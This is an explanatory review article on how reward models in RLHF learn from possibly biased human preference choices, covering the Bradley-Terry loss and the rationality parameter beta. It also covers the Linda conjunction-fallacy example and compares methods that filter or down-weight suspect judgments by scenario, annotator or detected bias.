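# Filtering and weighting biased human feedback when training reward models

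## How a reward model learns from choices that may be biased

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments of their output. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these choices to score any answer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score well. People sometimes choose badly because they hurry, misread the question, or make predictable errors of reasoning known as cognitive biases, and the reward model learns from those choices just as it does from careful ones. Researchers have tried discarding suspect judgments, giving them less weight, and reversing them, but they disagree on how to recognise a suspect judgment.

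### From choices to a trained model

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the method into three steps, the first of which is collecting feedback. An annotator, usually paid, sees a prompt and two candidate answers from a language model and picks one answer. This pick is the choice. The prompt and the two answers together are the scenario, which is the same whichever answer the annotator picks.

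Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes early work in which annotators marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, which the developers then reduced to a binary signal. The training data consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. "Chosen" means only that the answer was better than the other one shown, and both can be wrong.

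Next, developers fit the reward model to these choices. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that scored high. Developers usually add a penalty for differing too much from the starting model because, as Casper and colleagues note, language models often learn to write nonsense without one. Annotators have no direct input at this stage, so if the reward model scores the wrong kind of answer highly, the language model learns to write that kind.

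### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) for the reward of candidate answer A and r(B) for that of B. Then:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the same formula, with β at 1, from a simpler starting point. Each answer has a positive strength, and the probability that A wins is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as e^r, this probability simplifies to the logistic function of the reward gap. Because the probability depends only on the gap, adding ten points to every answer's reward doesn't change it.

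β is the rationality parameter. It expresses how reliably choices follow the reward gap. Suppose A's reward is 2 points above B's. With β = 1 the formula gives logistic(2), so annotators pick A about 88 percent of the time. With β = 0.1 it gives logistic(0.2), about 55 percent, which is barely better than a coin toss. The two answers are just as far apart in both cases. What differs is how much a single pick reveals about the distance, and at β = 0 it reveals nothing.

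Training then minimises a loss, which for each choice is:

loss = −log logistic(β(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

Minimizing the average loss over the dataset makes the recorded choices as probable as the formula allows. If a reward model scores A 2 points above B and β = 1, the loss is 2.13 when the annotator chooses B and 0.13 when the annotator chooses A. With β = 0.1, the losses are 0.80 and 0.60, so the disagreement adds much less to the loss. The choice of B also changes the reward gap less, because the slope of the loss is about sixteen times smaller, so β in effect acts as a weight on the choice.

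Standard practice is to use one β for the whole dataset, which means assuming that people deviate from their real preferences through uniform random noise. Changing that single value does little in principle, since halving β and doubling every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged. β can help counter bias when it varies from choice to choice. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*.

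### The Linda problem

A famous question from psychology shows what a biased choice looks like as training data. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave 142 undergraduates a sketch of a fictitious woman called Linda and asked which of two statements about her was more probable. The sketch described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations.

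- A: Linda works as a bank teller.
- B: Linda works as a bank teller and is also an active feminist.

Eighty-five percent of the students chose B, but B cannot be more probable than A, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If 5 in 100 women who fit the sketch work as bank tellers, and 4 of those 5 are active feminists, then A has a 5 percent chance of being true and B has a 4 percent chance. Adding a condition can never raise the probability. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy and attributed it to people judging by resemblance, since B sounds more like Linda.

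A long-standing objection is that the wording is ambiguous. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, quote the economist Colin Camerer's version: when A appears next to B, readers may take A to mean "a bank teller and not a feminist", and on that reading picking B breaks no rule. Tversky and Kahneman had tried to remove this ambiguity. When one group of students rated both statements on a nine-point scale, 82 percent rated B higher. When another group saw A reworded as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the figure fell to 57 percent. So ambiguity probably explains some of the effect, but a majority still made the error after the rewording.

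If an RLHF annotator is given the sketch and the question as a prompt, with A and B as the candidate answers, and picks B, the dataset gains one record: this prompt, B chosen, A rejected. The loss on that record is −log logistic(β(r(B) − r(A))), and training can reduce it only by raising B's reward relative to A's. The record doesn't show whether the annotator judged by resemblance, read A differently or misclicked. One of Tversky and Kahneman's participants, after accepting that the conjunction rule was valid, protested, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." An annotator told to pick the better answer could fairly object in the same way.

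A second annotator sees the same scenario and picks A. Horter and colleagues imagine this annotator as having statistical training, which does help, although 36 percent of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still committed the fallacy on the rating version. People can also choose correctly without such training. When Charness and colleagues repeated the original question with students in California, 58 percent of those working alone got it wrong. Among those told that there was a correct answer and that it would earn them four dollars, 33 percent did. A scenario that most people get wrong can therefore still produce many correct choices. The second annotator adds a line with A chosen and B rejected, and much of the disagreement between methods is about how to treat that line.

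### Random error and systematic bias

Some bad choices are accidents. Suppose careful annotators would pick A over B 90 percent of the time, which at β = 1 corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2. If inattention reverses one choice in five at random, A's share falls to 74 percent and the fitted gap to about 1.0. Random error averages out in the sense that A still ranks above B, and collecting more choices makes that ordering more certain.

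Reward models do in fact tolerate a good deal of it. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment that corrupted a growing share of the training labels at random and then measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of how often a reward model scores the better answer higher. With a quarter of the labels corrupted, accuracy was 0.804. With half it was 0.757, and with three quarters still 0.722. Only when every label was random did it drop to 0.532, close to the 0.5 of pure guessing. (The experiment also included a "systematic shift" in the labels, which did almost no harm. That shift was a calibration error in the use of a rating scale, a much milder thing than preferring the wrong answer.)

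The Linda problem is different. If 85 percent of annotators pick B, the best-fitting reward model scores B about 1.7 points higher than A. That estimate is a little rough with 142 annotators, and increasing their number to 142,000 would make it precise but just as wrong. In the data from Charness and colleagues, a reward model fitted to the choices of students with no money at stake would put B ahead by 0.3, while one fitted to the choices of students with four dollars at stake would put A ahead by 0.7. The model's ranking would therefore depend on the annotators' working conditions. Casper and colleagues point out that RLHF annotators are often paid per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners.

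*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model is likely to absorb distortions caused by the state a rater is in while judging. This is because such a distortion favors one direction, is concentrated on the prompts where the rater's state affects the judgment, and can affect many raters at once if they share working conditions. The distortion need not be large. In the paper's worked example, a preference moves from 0.50 to 0.53, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.12 at β = 1. Training the language model against those rewards can make the bias more visible in what it writes.

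Agreement between annotators is a poor guide to which kind of error is present. Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates of 63 to 77 percent from several large RLHF projects, some between annotators and others between annotators and researchers. Standard methods treat the remaining disagreement as noise, even when it comes from people wanting different things. High agreement doesn't rule out bias either, because annotators who all make the same mistake will agree with each other.

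People also make shared mistakes outside psychology puzzles. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) looked for one among crowdworkers judging ordinary chatbot output. They had five language models from that year answer how-to questions, summarise news articles and write product descriptions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and unsure, and collected a baseline group of answers without such instructions. Crowdworkers were told to look things up on Wikipedia or Google and mark whether each answer contained factual errors. The researchers then checked a subset of 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

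Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.3 percent of the baseline answers, 7.1 percent of the cautious ones and 2.2 percent of the assertive ones. The researchers reported errors in 20.3, 12.5 and 24.6 percent, respectively. By the researchers' count, the assertive answers were wrong about twice as often as the cautious ones, while the crowdworkers reported more errors in the cautious answers. Simple carelessness does not explain this reversal, because most of the crowdworkers were paying attention. In a companion experiment, when the researchers planted an answer that belonged to a different prompt, crowdworkers rated it below the answer next to it more than 97 percent of the time.

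Hosking and colleagues concede that their own annotations in this experiment are not strictly unbiased, and they noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. Their crowdworkers also marked errors and gave scores from 1 to 5, whereas RLHF annotators typically choose between two answers, so applying these results to reward models requires an inference. That inference is plausible because ratings of assertiveness from one group of annotators correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores from another, though good answers may simply sound more assured. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) later extended the concern about confident answers beyond English.

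### What to score, and what to do with the score

Any method for handling possibly biased choices must specify what it scores. A scenario-level score estimates how likely people are to judge badly in a given scenario, and it is the same whichever answer they pick. A response-level score uses the annotator's answer to estimate how likely it is that bias shaped that particular choice. An annotator-level score estimates one person's reliability across all their judgments.

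The other decision is what to do with the score. Filtering removes data from training. Weighting keeps the data but gives some of it less influence, for example through a lower β. Correcting reverses the recorded choice. Keeping leaves the data unchanged. For the two annotators who saw the Linda question, one of whom picked B and the other A, the results of each combination are as follows.

| Score attached to | Filter | Weight | Correct | Keep |
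|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario: the Linda question misleads people | Both choices go | Both choices count less, by the same amount | No basis for a correction, since the score is the same for A and B | Both choices count in full |
| Choice: picking B looks like the conjunction fallacy | The choice of B goes, the choice of A stays | The choice of B counts less, the choice of A counts in full | The choice of B becomes a choice of A | Both choices count in full |
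| Annotator: the person who picked B has a poor record | All of that person's choices go, on Linda and on everything else | All of that person's choices count less | All of that person's choices flip, which makes sense only for someone wrong more often than right | Both choices count in full |

The annotator row assumes that the person who picked B has the poor record, but whether that is true depends on how reliability is measured. If it means agreeing with other annotators, the person who picked A is in the minority on the Linda question, and a run of such questions would mark the better reasoner as the unreliable one. Scoring the choice avoids this, provided there is a way to recognise the conjunction fallacy when an annotator commits it.

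## Weighting by how unreliable the situation makes people

A scenario-level score doesn't require identifying fallacies in individual answers. Researchers developed such scores gradually, by asking what value β should have. Most had previously left it at 1 or picked a convenient constant.

### A separate β for each type of feedback

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) asked whether the constant β mattered. They studied robots, which people can teach by demonstrating a task, comparing two finished runs, or stopping a run partway. Steering a robot well is harder than saying which of two routes looks better, so a single β seemed unlikely to fit every type of feedback.

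The test world was a ten-by-ten grid of colored tiles with a hidden reward for each color. Simulated people first gave feedback on four reward functions that the learner already knew, five times for each. This left only β unknown, and the learner chose the value that made the feedback most probable. It then used that β to infer a new reward from five more pieces of feedback. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β led to much better behavior than β = 1, and to about the same behavior as the true value.

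Overestimating β did far more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks the worse of two runs whose true rewards differ by 2. Under the true reward, the probability of that mistake is 45 percent if β = 0.1, 12 percent if β = 1, and about two in a billion if β = 10. A learner that assumes β = 10 will almost rule out the true reward after one such mistake. A learner that assumes too low a β only stays unsure for longer. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side when β can't be measured well, although a low β made the estimated reward values less accurate in their simulations.

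They also simulated people whose errors were systematic. Myopic people undervalued later rewards, "extremal" people judged a run by its most intense moment, and optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes. No value of β describes them correctly, but fitting one still helped with the first two biases. For simulated people who were both myopic and extremal, the learner lost 37 percent of the achievable reward with β = 1, 11 percent with a fitted β, and 5 percent with an exact model of the bias. (These figures count only reward above what random behavior would earn.) Fitting didn't help with optimism, because the best β for one reward function wasn't the best for another.

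Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a fitted β can approximate many systematic biases. Their evidence from demonstrations is that fitting β helped with two of the three biases they simulated. For comparisons, the usual feedback in RLHF, they simulated only myopia, and fitting β helped there too, though over a narrower range of settings.

Their user study had seven participants, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately hard to use. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which participants got almost entirely right anyway. The study therefore provides little evidence about annotators comparing two pieces of medical advice.

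Using a separate β for each feedback type also makes little difference for language models if all their feedback consists of comparisons, because the whole dataset then has a single β.

### A β for each question and each teacher

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, replaced the number with a function. One of their examples was an earlier project that had trained some annotators to judge summaries of Reddit posts and others to judge summaries of CNN articles. A person's reliability then depends on the question as well as on the person. For two runs σ₁ and σ₂, each teacher has a function β(σ₁, σ₂), and:

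P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(β(σ₁, σ₂) × (r(σ₁) − r(σ₂)))

In their simulations, the function is bell-shaped and peaks at 1 in the middle of a teacher's specialty. Some pairs lie outside every teacher's specialty, and all the teachers choose between those more or less at random. The function depends on the pair and the teacher, but not on which run the teacher picks.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested the idea with PEBBLE, an RLHF algorithm for simulated control tasks, and four synthetic teachers. When the algorithm picked a teacher at random for each comparison, its average final reward was 396 for balancing a pole on a cart and 259 for making a figure walk. When it sent each comparison to the teacher with the highest β, the averages rose to 756 and 890. They ran each condition five times. The walking gain is much larger than the variation between runs, but the pole-balancing gain is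 only suggestive because the standard deviations were above 330 in both conditions.

The experiment used β to choose which teacher to ask each question, not to give any teacher's choices less weight in training. The algorithm also had direct access to the teachers' β functions, which the researchers acknowledge is impossible with real people.

Later work tries to learn these functions from data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) fits the reward together with a reliability function that depends on the teacher's context. Reliability can be negative for teachers who tend to prefer the worse answer. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) fits a temperature for each group of values that an annotation reflects. The temperature divides the reward gap, so it acts as an inverse β. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) fits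 one β per crowdworker, which makes it an annotator-level method.

Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, observe that reward models for language models often put too much weight on length or agreement with the user, and too little on factual correctness. They trace much of this to annotators who lack the knowledge or resources to judge well. They adjust the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback can be expected to match that person's true preferences, whereas one existing remedy is to ask annotators only easy questions. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factuality than those from existing methods.

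*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends this line of work by proposing to model what evaluators believe an AI system is doing, so that developers can interpret feedback based on a false belief. It also characterises the cases where the feedback stays ambiguous even with such a model.

### The case for scoring the situation

When 55 percent of annotators pick A and 45 percent pick B, the two answers may be about equally good, or A may be much better in a way most people can't see. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". With β fixed at 1, the reward model infers a reward gap of 0.2 in either case. If developers know that the difference was hard to spot and that β was 0.1, the same votes imply a gap of 2.

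Hidden differences matter most for safety, because annotators tend to approve fluent answers that subtly mislead. Simulations can easily leave these differences out. For example, in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), whose noise scheme draws on Ghosal and colleagues, simulated people err mainly on pairs with similar rewards.

A constant β can also put answers in the wrong order when every majority is right. Xing constructs an example with three answers, whose true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. People find B against C easy to judge and the other two pairs hard. At one setting of the example, the numbers are:

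| Pair | True reward gap | β | Share picking the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

If each pair appears equally often, a reward model with a single β scores B at about 1.1, A at about 1.0 and C at 0. B ranks first because its win over C was so lopsided. With the correct β for each pair, the model recovers scores of 2, 1 and 0 from the same votes. Xing also finds signs of the problem in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. These votes contain more rock-paper-scissors patterns than sampling noise would produce, and no single set of scores can represent such patterns.

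The strongest argument for this approach is that it doesn't require deciding whether any particular person was wrong, which is hard even when the true rewards are known. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate how accurately a single recorded choice can be classified as reversed or faithful, assuming known rewards and equal prior odds. With β at 1, the best possible test is wrong 12 percent of the time when the reward gap is 2, and 45 percent of the time when the gap is 0.2 and choices are close to random. A scenario-level score needs only the rate at which people err, which a developer can estimate from many people.

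Weighting by situation also limits how much the developer's opinions affect the weights, since nobody loses influence for reaching a conclusion the developer dislikes. However, it gives less weight to everyone in an unreliable situation, including people who reasoned well.

Finding the right β is harder. Xing proves that we can't separate the reward from people's attention and default leanings using their choices alone. Almost any ranking will fit the votes if we can choose the attention and leanings freely. Separating them requires other information, such as calibration questions with known answers, or response times and eye movements, which Xing examines in data from a perceptual task. More votes are a poor substitute because the number needed to tell which answer is better grows with 1/β². A scenario with β = 0.1 needs about a hundred times as many votes as one with β = 1.

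### Disagreement as a stand-in for difficulty

Developers rarely have calibration or eye-tracking data, but some have several annotators' votes on the same scenario, and recent methods use the disagreement among them. By Xing's argument, a split vote can't show whether a pair is hard to judge because the options are close or because the difference between them is hidden. This may not matter if the aim is only to rely less on pairs that carry little information.

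Huang, Zong and colleagues call their version Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, ICML 2026). They apply it to direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. DPO trains the language model directly on people's choices, using an implicit reward model instead of a separate one.

The method first estimates the annotators' collective preference for every pair (A, B or a tie). It uses these estimated preferences to estimate how often each annotator votes correctly, then revises the preferences by giving more weight to the more accurate annotators. It repeats this until the estimates converge, then drops any pair whose most probable preference is a tie.

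The remaining pairs get a weight. Let p be the share of the vote that went to A, counting only annotators who took a side and counting reliable ones more. H(p) is the entropy of that split, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the vote is even. Then:

s = 1 − H(p)

weight = ½(tanh(s) + 1)

With four equally reliable annotators, the formula gives 0.88 for a 4–0 vote, 0.59 for 3–1 and 0.50 for 2–2. A tied pair that passes the first step therefore keeps more than half the influence of a unanimous one. The weight multiplies the loss, while β multiplies the reward gap inside it. Lowering the weight reduces a pair's influence on training, whereas lowering β would lead the model to fit a large reward gap to a narrow majority.

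Huang and colleagues trained two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on two datasets with three training methods, for twelve tests in all. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and the part of HelpSteer2 that preserves disagreement has 11,824 comparisons. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of annotations as one person. Compared with ordinary training, the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, adjusted for answer length, rose in all twelve tests, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries, rose in ten. The largest gains came where ordinary training had gone badly wrong. Llama trained with SimPO on HelpSteer2 went from 6.1 to 26.1 percent on Arena-Hard, but it had scored 36.9 percent before any of this training.

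The disagreement weight accounts for little of this. Huang and colleagues removed each half of the method in turn, for Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Disagreement weight only | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Preference estimation only | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Both | 38.3 | 46.6 |

On its own, the weight did about as well as ordinary DPO. Combined with the estimation step, it raised each benchmark score by about a point, but the researchers list a single random seed, so a difference that small could be luck.

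Most of the benefit came from the estimation step, which also filters the data. On MultiPref it classed 29 percent of pairs as ties, compared with 12 percent under a simple vote, and on HelpSteer2 the share rose from 12 to 32 percent. Each pass through MultiPref took 19 percent less time, which almost exactly matches the drop in the number of pairs, although Huang and colleagues attribute the faster training partly to the weighting. A cruder filter also gave some of the benefit. When they dropped the 4 percent of annotations that annotators had marked as unsure or as guesses, DPO reached 45.2 percent on Arena-Hard, though only 36.1 on the length-adjusted benchmark.

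*RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026) tests agreement as a weight more directly, using 5,536 social media posts that six people each labelled as sexist or not. It used the majority label as the chosen answer and duplicated every post on which at least five of the six agreed. The model scored 0.826 on F1, a standard accuracy measure, against 0.821 for ordinary DPO, which is a statistical tie. A model trained on half of the posts, picked mainly for high agreement, scored 0.819, and one trained on a random half scored 0.814.

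Wang and colleagues also trained a model on only the 665 posts where the six had split three against three. It scored 0.653, well below the starting model's 0.724. Evenly split cases are poor training data by themselves, but they did no measurable harm when mixed with the rest, and giving them less relative weight did not help. This fits the earlier finding that reward models tolerate a lot of random error.

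Several other recent methods weight each pair separately, though not always based on the scenario. *SP^2DPO* (2026) sets a separate training strength for every pair and suggests reducing it when assessments of the pair disagree, but does not test this thoroughly. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) leaves out pairs that are too difficult for the model, identified by training several reference models and finding the pairs they still get wrong. In one comparison, this raised the win rate from 12.5 to 28.9 percent. Luo and colleagues reduce the weight of a choice when the model being trained contradicts it. These last two methods depend on which answer the annotator picked, so the same scenario can count fully for one person and hardly at all for another.

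The serious weakness of using disagreement is that it misses the mistakes people share. If 85 percent of annotators choose the wrong statement about Linda, a random panel of four will be unanimously wrong 52 percent of the time, and that pair will get the maximum weight. Only about one panel in ten will split evenly. Huang and colleagues' example of a low-consistency pair is a MultiPref question about how to keep food warm, where both answers were lists of reasonable tips and the vote was 2–2. They note that people may have different standards. Their method would give the typical Linda panel more weight than the warm food panel, even though the warm food panel made no obvious mistake. Horter and colleagues also let reliability vary from case to case, but they do so through β and look for signs of cognitive bias instead of disagreement.

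## Weighting by whether the chosen answer looks biased

Horter and colleagues attach the score to the choice, so the two annotators who disagreed about Linda no longer count the same. Their bias detector is a language model that reads the prompt, both candidate answers and the annotator's pick. It estimates the probability, D, that a cognitive bias shaped the pick. A formula then converts D into a rationality parameter:

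β = logistic(k(θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k controls how steeply β falls around it. In the larger of the two experiments, k = 30 and θ = 0.40, which gives these values:

| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.998 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

A choice's weight drops from almost full to almost zero as D rises from 0.3 to 0.5, so the method comes close to filtering.

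Horter and colleagues want to give full weight to a statistically trained annotator who answers the Linda question correctly. In their other example, a patient with heart failure arrives with chest pain, and the doctor's answer mentions only the asthma already on the chart. That suggests anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first piece of information. A scenario-level score would probably miss this because nothing in the scenario makes a mistake likely.

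### How one annotator can outweigh three

Suppose four people answer the Linda question. Three pick B, the feminist bank teller, and the detector gives those picks D = 0.5. One picks A, with D = 0.2. If β is 1 for everyone, the reward model fits these choices best when it scores B about 1.1 points above A. If β is set from the detector's values instead, the best fit scores A about 2.5 points above B, because β is only 0.05 for each of the three picks of B.

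A single pick wins against three others if its β is more than three times theirs, and against five if its β is more than five times theirs. A constant β can't meet either condition because it is the same for every pick.

Weighting helps only if at least one person correctly picks A. If all four people choose B, a low β makes the reward model learn more slowly, but every record still pushes B's reward up relative to A's. On the Linda question, about half of all four-person panels would have nobody who picks A.

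### Simulated annotators and two sets of trick questions

Horter and colleagues took questions from two existing datasets, reduced each to a right answer and a biased answer, and generated the choices between them without human annotators. In the main experiments, every training question has three records in which the biased answer wins and one in which the right answer wins. Each question therefore has a dissenting choice, whereas real panels of annotators are often unanimous.

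*Balancing Rigor and Utility* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the smaller dataset, BRU, to test language models. A psychologist wrote its 205 multiple-choice questions with input from a medical data expert. The questions cover eight biases, including the base rate fallacy (ignoring how common something is), the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. Horter and colleagues took the right answers from BRU's answer key. For the biased answers, they had a language model pick the option most in line with the relevant bias.

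The larger dataset, CogBias, comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). Malberg and colleagues wrote a pair of question templates for each of 30 biases and had GPT-4o fill them in for 200 management scenarios, five times each, which makes 30,000 cases. They ask people not to train models on the data, but gave Horter and colleagues permission to. Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping, which they consider a social bias, kept the 29,000 cases on the other 29 biases, and set aside 2,900 of them for testing.

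### The two detectors

For BRU, the detector was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which scored the biased answer higher than the right one in 98 percent of pairs. Because a language model had picked the biased answers, that figure partly measures how well language models agree with each other.

For CogBias, Horter and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model that they could run themselves. They asked it which of the two answers was more biased, repeated the question with the answers in the opposite order, and turned its probabilities for the two options into D. The two probabilities add up to 1, so one answer in every pair should have a D of at least 0.5 and therefore a β of about 0.05 or less. The detector only compares the answers, so this holds even when neither is biased.

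With k = 30, it also takes very little to change the outcome. If the detector leans 52 to 48 towards calling B more biased, a pick of A gets a β of 0.083 and a pick of B gets 0.027. The first is about three times the second, which is just enough in principle to overturn a three-to-one majority. (In practice such small values of β would make training on that question slow.)

Mistral also consistently scored the less biased answer as the more biased one for some biases. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples per bias, or 580 in total, to find these reversals. They then inverted the detector's scores for the affected biases, so a detector that was right 30 percent of the time became right 70 percent of the time. After this correction, the detector ranked 82.2 percent of held-out pairs correctly.

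The detector wasn't trained on correct answers, as Horter and colleagues stress, but other parts of the procedure use them to decide which scores to invert and to choose k and θ by trying out combinations on validation questions. BRU is a partial exception, because θ there is the median D in the training data, which can be computed without correct answers. But k is 100, so β drops from 0.95 to 0.05 as D rises by just 0.06.

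A developer with real preference data would have to obtain such labels. Five hundred and eighty is not many, but someone has to decide what the unbiased answer is in each case. The right settings may also differ between groups of annotators, as Horter and colleagues acknowledge.

### What the trained models chose

Horter and colleagues trained a reward model based on Mistral-7B, an open language model from 2023, on the weighted choices. They then used it to train another copy of Mistral-7B with a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The model only had to reply A or B, so the results show little about how it would write a longer answer.

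On CogBias, the model trained with the detector's β picked the right answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent for Mistral-7B before this training. Horter and colleagues also trained models with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and one with a random β for each question. All of these scored about 1.8 percent.

The 1.8 percent is far below the quarter of training choices that favored the right answer. The reinforcement learning step probably explains the gap. The reward model scores the biased answer higher, and GRPO favors the higher-scoring answer even when the lead is modest, so a three-to-one preference in the data becomes a near-total one in the finished model.

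These baselines were bound to fail, because the majority determines the result when all the choices on a question share the same β, and the experiment made the majority wrong on every question. They show how much damage consistent bias can do, but beating them is only weak evidence for the new method. The comparison with the untrained model is more informative.

Horter and colleagues also varied the proportion of biased choices:

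| Right choices to biased choices | β fixed at 1: right answers (%) | β from the detector: right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8 | 53.5 |
| Varied at random between questions | 49.3 | 83.7 |

The weighted model beat the untrained one in every row, but its accuracy fell by almost 30 points as the biased choices went from half of the data to five sixths (1 to 5), where it was only slightly better than chance. So the biased choices still influence the model even when the detector assigns them a low β.

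In the first row, the choices for every question split evenly, so they contain no information about which answer is right, and a model with β fixed at 1 ends up near 50 percent. The weighted model must therefore have learned which answers are right from the detector. It scored 82.7 percent, almost the same as the detector's own accuracy of 82.2 percent on the validation pairs.

That row is also a better baseline than the untrained model, which scored 42.4 percent, below chance for a question with two options. Some of that may be real bias, but Mistral-7B is a base model, not trained to follow instructions, and it may sometimes fail to give a usable A or B. GRPO training included a bonus for answers in the right format, so a model could gain a few points without becoming less biased. The model with β fixed at 1 may have done this when it reached 47.9 percent on evenly split data. Measured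 from 47.9 percent, the improvement to 67.6 percent is about 20 points instead of 25.

Qwen3-8B, a more recent open model, improved from 45.8 to 60.0 percent with the same method. The gain is smaller than Mistral's, but it shows that the effect isn't limited to one model.

Horter and colleagues checked for side effects with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The CogBias-trained model scored half a point lower than the untrained one, with a confidence interval from 1.1 points lower to no change. They describe this as evidence that the model keeps its general performance. The result is somewhat reassuring, but one benchmark can't establish that for coding, conversation or other chatbot uses.

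### The small dataset and the transfer test

On BRU, the weighted model scored 49.2 percent, compared with 9 to 10 percent for the models with a fixed β. The test set had only 21 questions, so each one is worth almost five points. Horter and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question, which makes the score on those 21 questions precise but doesn't show how the model would do on others. The weighted model scored 8.3 points higher than the untrained one, a difference of less than two questions that was not statistically significant.

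In the paper's ablation study, which compares scenario and response scores, a run with what appears to be the same formula reached 54.6 percent. The five-point difference between the two runs shows how noisy a test this small is, and both results are close to chance. The method clearly prevented the collapse that the biased data caused with a fixed β, but the BRU results provide little evidence that it made the model good at avoiding these biases.

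Horter and colleagues then tested whether the BRU-trained model had learned something general. On 100 anchoring questions from CogBias, it chose the right answer 44.3 percent of the time, compared with 37.7 percent for the untrained model. The difference is statistically significant, and the researchers call the result surprising and encouraging.

There are reasons to be cautious about this gain. BRU has only 20 questions about anchoring, and 15 describe a situation and ask for an analysis of it. One describes shoppers who keep buying online and asks which psychological effect explains their behavior, with "anchoring bias" among the options. CogBias asks the model to make a decision while an irrelevant number is in view, which requires resisting the bias rather than naming it. Practice at replying A or B could also explain part of the gain, since 44.3 percent is still below chance. A model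 trained on the same BRU questions with a fixed β would be a better baseline than an untrained one.

### Success depends on the detector

The improvement from weighting varied widely by type of bias. For 21 of the 29 biases in CogBias, the detector was right more than 85 percent of the time, and the weighted model beat the fixed-β model by more than 80 points on each of them. For four biases, the detector was right less than 55 percent of the time, and the improvement was at most 1 point. Across all 29, the rank correlation between detector accuracy and improvement was 0.84.

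If each bias has about the same number of test questions, those 21 biases account for at least 58 of the 66 points by which the weighted model beat the fixed-β model overall. The detector's average accuracy of 82.2 percent is therefore misleading. It combines many biases on which the detector is almost always right with a few on which it does about as well as guessing.

Horter and colleagues point out that performance did not get worse even with a useless detector, but they are comparing against a model that was right only 1.8 percent of the time, which left almost no room for it to get worse. An untrained model answers about 42 percent of the questions correctly. Unless the four undetected biases were unusually hard for the untrained model, training on the biased choices made it much worse at them, and the weighting did nothing to prevent that.

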